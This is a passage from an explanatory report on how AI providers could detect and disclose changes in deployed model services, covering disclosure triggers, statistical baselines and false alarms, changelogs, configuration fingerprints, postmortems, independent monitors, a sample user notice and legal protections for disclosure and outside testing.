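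## How could such changes be disclosed?

A provider that finds an unexplained change in its service needs a rule for deciding whether to report it and to whom. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with a different duty.

### Components, drift and capabilities

The component trigger requires a provider to log any change to the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the computation budget. The provider must log the change within a fixed period, even if nobody can measure an effect. The log would have included OpenAI's cuts to thinking time in January 2026 and the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt. For an accidental change, the period would have to start when the provider discovers it.

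Under the drift trigger, the provider must update its documentation if the service's answers to a large set of fixed prompts change by more than a threshold. The answers might shift in meaning, for example, or follow a requested format less reliably. The trigger can catch an unattributed change because it applies whatever the cause. It could also catch the effects of new chips and serving software, which Abraham and Bucknall's list of components omits.

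The capability trigger applies if a change moves the model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses in a fixed safety test, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation that the EU AI Act requires for the most advanced models.

Under this system, anyone could read a public log of component changes, but drift would trigger updates to documentation that goes mainly to regulators and to companies that build on the model. If a chatbot got worse without a component change, its subscribers might hear nothing. Providers could fix this by putting measured drift in the same public log. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the drift thresholds or which earlier state of the service to compare with.

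### When to tell users

Ferrario and Hatherley offer a more precise rule for deciding when users should hear about an update. Before deployment, the provider chooses measurements that matter for the system's purpose, such as its accuracy for different groups of patients. It records them at deployment and takes them again at each update. It then calculates how far the system has moved. One simple way is to add up the absolute differences:

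Δ = |m₁(t) − m₁(0)| + |m₂(t) − m₂(0)| + … + |mₙ(t) − mₙ(0)|

m₁(0) is the value of the first measurement at deployment, and m₁(t) is its value now. If three measurements have moved by 1, 0.5 and 2 points, Δ is the total, 3.5. The provider must disclose the update if Δ exceeds a threshold that suits the context and is low enough to catch changes that need no new legal assessment but could still mislead someone who knew the old behavior.

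Each person's role determines what they are told. In Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example, the doctor sees a banner: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Hospital managers get a structured summary, and auditors get the full technical record. The hospital acknowledges the notice so a later inquiry can establish who knew of the change. If the provider decides that an update falls below the threshold, it must record that decision and is accountable for it.

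The rule requires new measurements only when the provider releases an update, which leaves a gap for unattributed changes. A shift caused by heavier load or a faulty machine would go unmeasured until the next update. Taking the same measurements every week would close the gap.

Ciaperoni and colleagues instead aim to decide which changes need an explanation. By their definition, a behavioral shift occurs when a score changes by more than a set threshold from one version of a model to the next. The threshold is 10 percentage points in their medical example. After a shift, the developer writes a "transition report" on what changed, what probably caused it, what might reverse it and what remains unknown.

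They demonstrate this by training a small model on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts about urgent symptoms, the share of answers that recommended immediate care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. They also trained a copy of the model on correct medical advice, and its rate did not fall, which suggests that the bad advice caused the drop, not the extra training itself. A provider could use the same kind of control to check a suspected cause. The report is meant for the committee that approves a release, the engineers who investigate an incident, and outside auditors. It is far too technical to serve as a public notice, but it could support one.

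### Why the baseline matters

Suppose a provider must notify users when a score falls by at least 2 points, and eight updates each lower it by 0.8 points. If the provider compares each version only with the one before it, the rule never requires a notice, even though the score falls by 6.4 points in total. Comparing each version with the original would require a notice at the third update, when the total decline reaches 2.4 points.

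| Update | Fall from previous version | Fall from fixed baseline | Fall since last notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 (notice due) | 2.4 (notice due) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 (notice due) | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 (notice due) | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 (notice due) | 2.4 (notice due) |
| 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 (notice due) | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 (notice due) | 1.6 |

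Ciaperoni and colleagues define a shift by comparing each version with the previous one, though they also mention statistical methods that search a whole series of versions for the point where a score changed. Under their definition, the provider never owes a notice, even though the service ends up 6.4 points worse. Ferrario and Hatherley compare each version with the system at deployment, so their rule would require a notice at the third update, when the total decline reaches 2.4 points.

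However, a fixed baseline alone would require another notice at every later update, for six notices in all. Restarting the count after each notice reduces this to two, at the third and sixth updates. The second notice should still give the total loss of 4.8 points, because users told twice about a loss of 2.4 points might not add them up.

A fixed baseline can also miss a decline. If one update raises the score by 5 points and a later one lowers it by 5, the service is back where it started, but anyone who subscribed between the two updates now has a service that scores 5 points lower. Measuring from the last notice would reveal the decline if the provider had also announced the improvement. Better still, the provider could publish every result, so that users could compare today's service with the one they first paid for.

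### Noise and repeated testing

In practice the provider has to estimate these scores, and small tests produce many false alarms. Suppose the true success rate is 80% and the provider runs 500 tasks for the baseline and another 500 for each later check. The typical chance error in the difference (the standard error) is

√(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

An unchanged service would then appear to have fallen by 2 points or more in about one check in five. With 5,000 tasks each time, the standard error is 0.8 points and such false alarms occur in only about one check in 160. Even then, the provider would detect the real decline only about 69% of the time at the third update and about 93% of the time at the fourth.

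The baseline is the most important measurement to get right, because every later check is compared with it. If chance makes it one point too high, every later check will overstate the decline by one point.

A provider that tests many behaviors at once will find some apparent changes by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Ciaperoni and colleagues use the Holm correction, which ranks the p-values and applies stricter thresholds to the smallest ones. For 20 behaviors, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20), the next no higher than about 0.0026 (0.05 ÷ 19), and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but the provider needs almost twice as many tasks per behavior to detect the same decline at the strictest threshold. A provider that tests every week should still expect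 two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before notifying users.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest adding up absolute differences, but this makes noise a bigger problem because chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. If a provider tracks 20 behaviors, each with a standard error of 0.8 points, the total distance for an unchanged system will average about 13 points. The provider therefore has to measure how far an unchanged system appears to move and set the threshold above that.

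A notice rule should also specify whether the provider has to show that the model changed at all or that it changed by more than a set threshold. In the experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point fall ran from 8.6 to 29.0 points. They could be confident that the model had changed, but not quite that the change exceeded their own 10-point threshold.

### Changelogs and published prompts

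A changelog organized by layer would separately list changes to the model, system prompt, classifiers, routing and default settings. Someone who saw more refusals could check the classifier entries first. OpenAI's combined release notes instead label entries by product, such as API or Codex, so a reader can tell where a change applies but not necessarily which part of the system changed. Only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offer a machine-readable changelog, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

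A single date can mislead users when a provider releases a change gradually. OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Terra in its *ChatGPT release notes* on October 26, 2026, and told subscribers they could use it "as it reaches your account". This does little harm when people choose the new model from a menu. But users would need to know when a change to a default setting reached them, so the log should give the start and end of the rollout.

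Entries also tend to describe what the provider hoped to achieve. In May 2026, OpenAI described an updated GPT-5.5 Instant as "easier to read", with fewer overly long answers, but gave no measurements. OpenAI's notes also record an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Users can judge the models against the Model Spec, but a revision doesn't show whether the models changed. Nolan reported that when Claude Code users complained in the spring of 2026, Anthropic executives at first replied that the company had announced its changes in the public changelog. This reply didn't help users who wanted to know why their code had become worse.

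Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders compare each version with the last, word by word. Anthropic began publishing the prompts of its Claude chat apps in August 2024. xAI put Grok's on GitHub in May 2025, after someone altered the prompt without authorization and the chatbot started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publishing the prompt is a good way to expose that kind of tampering, provided the company publishes the version it is using.

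Publishing system prompts is less useful for predicting quality. The length limit in Claude Code looked like a harmless request to be brief, and even Anthropic did not foresee the harm. Anthropic's collection of chat app prompts would not have included it anyway, since Claude Code has its own system prompt.

### Identifiers for configurations and versions

A provider can also label each response with a code for the configuration that produced it. OpenAI's API does this in a field called `system_fingerprint`, and OpenAI tells developers to use it to monitor changes in the systems behind the model. According to Schmalbach's *What Is a System Fingerprint in LLM APIs?*, a new code shows that the provider has reported a different configuration, but not whether the weights, the software or the hardware changed. An unchanged code does not guarantee the same answers. Microsoft documents the field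 for OpenAI's models on Azure, and a third-party guide, *System Fingerprint*, describes one for xAI's Grok. However, there is no common standard, and the field can be empty.

Several configurations can be in use at once, so a different code is weak evidence of a change over time. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, an old thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer sent four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and got one code three times and another once. To detect a change, a developer would have to record many responses and watch for new codes or a shift in how often each one appears. OpenAI has also deprecated the `seed` setting, which made repeated requests more comparable and the codes easier to interpret.

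The codes would be much more useful if providers kept a public register that explained them. For example, a provider might note that a code first appeared on March 4 and that its configuration differs from the previous one only in default reasoning effort. Chatbots could show the code beside each answer. Users who disagreed online about whether a chatbot had become worse could then check whether they had used the same configuration, and the provider could group complaints by code.

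Content-hashed versions give stronger evidence. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by such a hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, a tester who records the hash can later confirm that the deployed version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. They found no other provider or host that offers this. The hash covers only the contents of the package, so it would not reveal a new router in front of the package. Customers also still have to trust that the host runs the version it names.

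Developers of closed models could publish hashes without releasing the weights, and an auditor with access to the weights could check the hashes. Hosts can also state the settings they use, as Together AI does for numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the other six hosts in their study could do the same but choose not to.

Providers don't always offer dated names. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main API functions, lists a dated snapshot of GPT-5.5 but none of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. A name without a date can still refer to a fixed model, but customers need the provider to confirm that it does.

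### Behavior reports, postmortems and public monitors

Logs and codes show users that a service changed, but users need measurements to learn whether it got better or worse. A provider could run the same tests on each product every month and publish a report comparing the results with a fixed baseline and with the previous month's results. The report should cover the app and the coding agent as well as the API, because the Claude Code faults of 2026 did not affect the API.

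No major provider is known to publish such a report. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish safety comparisons between versions, so they already have much of the tools and processes they would need. But those comparisons cover new releases, not changes to a model in the months after its release.

A postmortem explains an incident after the provider has investigated it. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults is a good example in most respects. It gives the dates, the affected products and models, and why testing missed the problems. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt, to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It has also begun to explain product decisions on X and GitHub.

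The main weaknesses of Anthropic's postmortem were the lack of measurements and the delay. Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, told Nolan he was glad that Anthropic was addressing the problem, "but a month to get this out is crummy". Providers usually have to find the cause of a change before they can publish a postmortem, so it is a poor first notice of a change whose cause is still unknown. They could publish the measured decline immediately and the postmortem later.

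Independent monitors can disclose changes without waiting for the provider. Some track log probabilities or compare samples of text, which can detect many changes cheaply, and others run fixed coding tasks every day. In late January 2026 MarginLab, one of the monitors that run daily tasks, reported that Claude Code's score on a coding benchmark had fallen by about 4% over a month. In the public discussion that followed, an Anthropic engineer wrote that the company had introduced a fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. The reply gave users a cause and dates for one real problem, but it didn't settle whether the tracker was right, because a two-day fault can't account for most of a month's decline.

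MarginLab ran only 50 tasks a day, so the margin of error for a single day was about 14 points either way. A month of results is much more informative. Monitors could also check the providers' own records. Abraham and Bucknall suggest calculating the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry and the share of retired versions with no deprecation notice.

### A notice for an unexplained decline

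A useful notice does not need to name a cause, but it should say how much worse the service has become, which the Anthropic status message that Willison (2025) quoted did not. A fuller notice, here for a fictional coding agent with a gradual decline, might read:

> **Lower success on edits to several files (November 16, 2026)** Our coding agent now fails more often at tasks that require changes to several files. In our tests, its success rate on these tasks fell from 80% in September to 74% in early November, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the difference. The decline began between October 5 and October 19 and affects the desktop app and the command-line tool on all paid plans. We found no clear change on single-file tasks, but we could have missed one smaller than about 2 points. We have not yet tested the API. We do not know the cause, and no single update matches the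 timing. We used the same tasks throughout, so a change in how people use the agent cannot explain the result. If you have accepted edits to several files since October 5, we recommend testing that code again. The High setting scored 79% on the same tasks, and we will not charge extra usage for it until we fix the problem. You may also cancel by December 31 and receive a refund for the period since October 5. We will post an update on November 30, even if we have not found the cause by then.

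The figures assume 5,000 test tasks in each period. Users can tell where to look for mistakes from the kind of task named, and which work to check from the dates. By admitting what it has not tested, the provider avoids implying that everything else is fine. Promising an update on a fixed date also makes it harder to abandon the issue.

Most users would need only the first sentence and the advice about testing old code, which could appear in a banner inside the product with a link to the rest. The provider could show the banner only to people who had edited several files since October 5. If the decline had been in medical advice, the provider should contact everyone who might have relied on that advice, including people who had since canceled.

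### How disclosure can fail

A provider may tune its service to the test even without intending to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. The scores then stay high while other behavior gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they accept that neither would eliminate the problem.

Changing the questions also weakens the fixed baseline, because a fall from 80% to 76% might only mean the new questions are harder. To check this, testers can run the old and new sets side by side for a while. If the same service scores 80% on the old set and 76% on the new one in the same week, the new set is about 4 points harder. Testers should also keep some of the old questions secret for as long as possible. A provider can see every question sent to it, so outsiders should send theirs through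 ordinary accounts.

A strict component trigger would require an entry for every edit to a system prompt, and a large provider may make dozens of small changes in a month. To avoid overloading users, the provider should record most of these only in a searchable log and reserve notices in the product for changes that have a measured effect above the threshold or create a serious risk.

An average can hide a large change for a small group. If a provider tests a new configuration on 2% of users and it lowers their success rate by 20 points, the average for all users falls by only 0.4 points (0.02 × 20), far below a 2-point threshold. The provider should measure each version in an A/B test separately and stop the test if one does badly. Telling participants in advance could distort the results, but the provider can announce that it runs such tests, show a configuration code beside each answer,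 and tell participants afterward which version they had. Waiting until afterward would be hard to justify for a test that might affect medical advice.

Personalization makes this harder because no two users get quite the same service. A test account with no stored memory may work perfectly while long-term users get worse answers. The provider could also maintain and measure test accounts with fixed histories, such as a year of a programmer's saved preferences. These accounts would not represent everyone, but they would catch faults that appear only once a history has built up.

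### Should a candid postmortem be usable in court?

A company's detailed explanation of a failure gives plaintiffs evidence, as Anthropic's postmortem did in *Pascual*. Abraham and Bucknall say providers would resist their proposed triggers partly because of greater exposure to audits. A safe harbor, which protects people from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, might make candor less risky.

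Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. But the rule may not protect a postmortem. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that it did not cover a company's analysis of what had gone wrong. By that reasoning, the rule might protect Anthropic's decision to restore high effort, but not its explanation of why medium effort had been a mistake.

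Congress went further in 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. Many companies had been reluctant to discuss whether their computers could handle the year 2000, because customers might sue them over what they admitted. The act generally prevented plaintiffs from using a company's readiness disclosure against the company to prove that the disclosure was true. Companies remained liable for faulty products, and courts could lift the protection in cases of fraud or bad faith.

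A similar law for AI services would have a serious drawback. Manufacturers with year 2000 problems usually had business customers who could test the products themselves. AI subscribers often can't prove a small decline without the provider's help, so keeping the provider's postmortem out of court could remove their best evidence. They might obtain internal records in discovery, but only if they first knew enough to file a plausible complaint.

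A narrower safe harbor would be easier to defend. It could protect a provider from civil penalties and punitive damages if the provider published a complete account within, say, 30 days of finding a problem and automatically refunded the affected customers. Customers could still cite the account to claim a refund or recover actual losses. The provider would lose this protection if it had deliberately concealed the problem or left out important facts. Providers would then have a reason to disclose problems early.

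There is little evidence yet that such a law is necessary. Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code faults without any special protection, and companies may delay disclosure more because they are unsure how bad a problem is than because they fear a lawsuit. A mandatory notice would also reduce the need for an incentive. The case for protection is strongest for details a company volunteers beyond the required notice, such as why its own tests failed.

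### Protecting people who test services

Outside testing needs protection too, because some terms of service restrict it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, which might require testers to publish their methods and notify the provider within a fixed period. Similar protections exist for whistleblowers and in copyright law.

Legal protection for outsiders who test AI services and publish the results would be more straightforward than a safe harbor for postmortems, since it would help outsiders gather evidence without taking any away from users. US law already provides some of this protection. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, expressly including performance assessments. The act deals less directly with the testing itself, and a research institute with a negotiated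 contract may not qualify.

The proposed limit to testers without commercial motives is too strict. It could exclude business customers, as well as a newspaper or a monitor that sells subscriptions to cover its costs. A better condition would restrict how testers use the results, allowing them to measure a service and publish the findings but not to train a competing model on its answers.

A right to test is also of little use if the provider can close the tester's account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two separate protections for AI researchers, one against legal action and one against losing access. Both are necessary here, since a monitor that loses access for a month will have a month-long gap in its baseline. Providers would still need to be able to stop tests that overload their systems or attack other users.

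Testers should notify the provider after collecting their data but before publishing. If they had to identify themselves before testing, the provider could give their accounts better service than everyone else's. The provider should have enough time to point out errors but no power to block the results.
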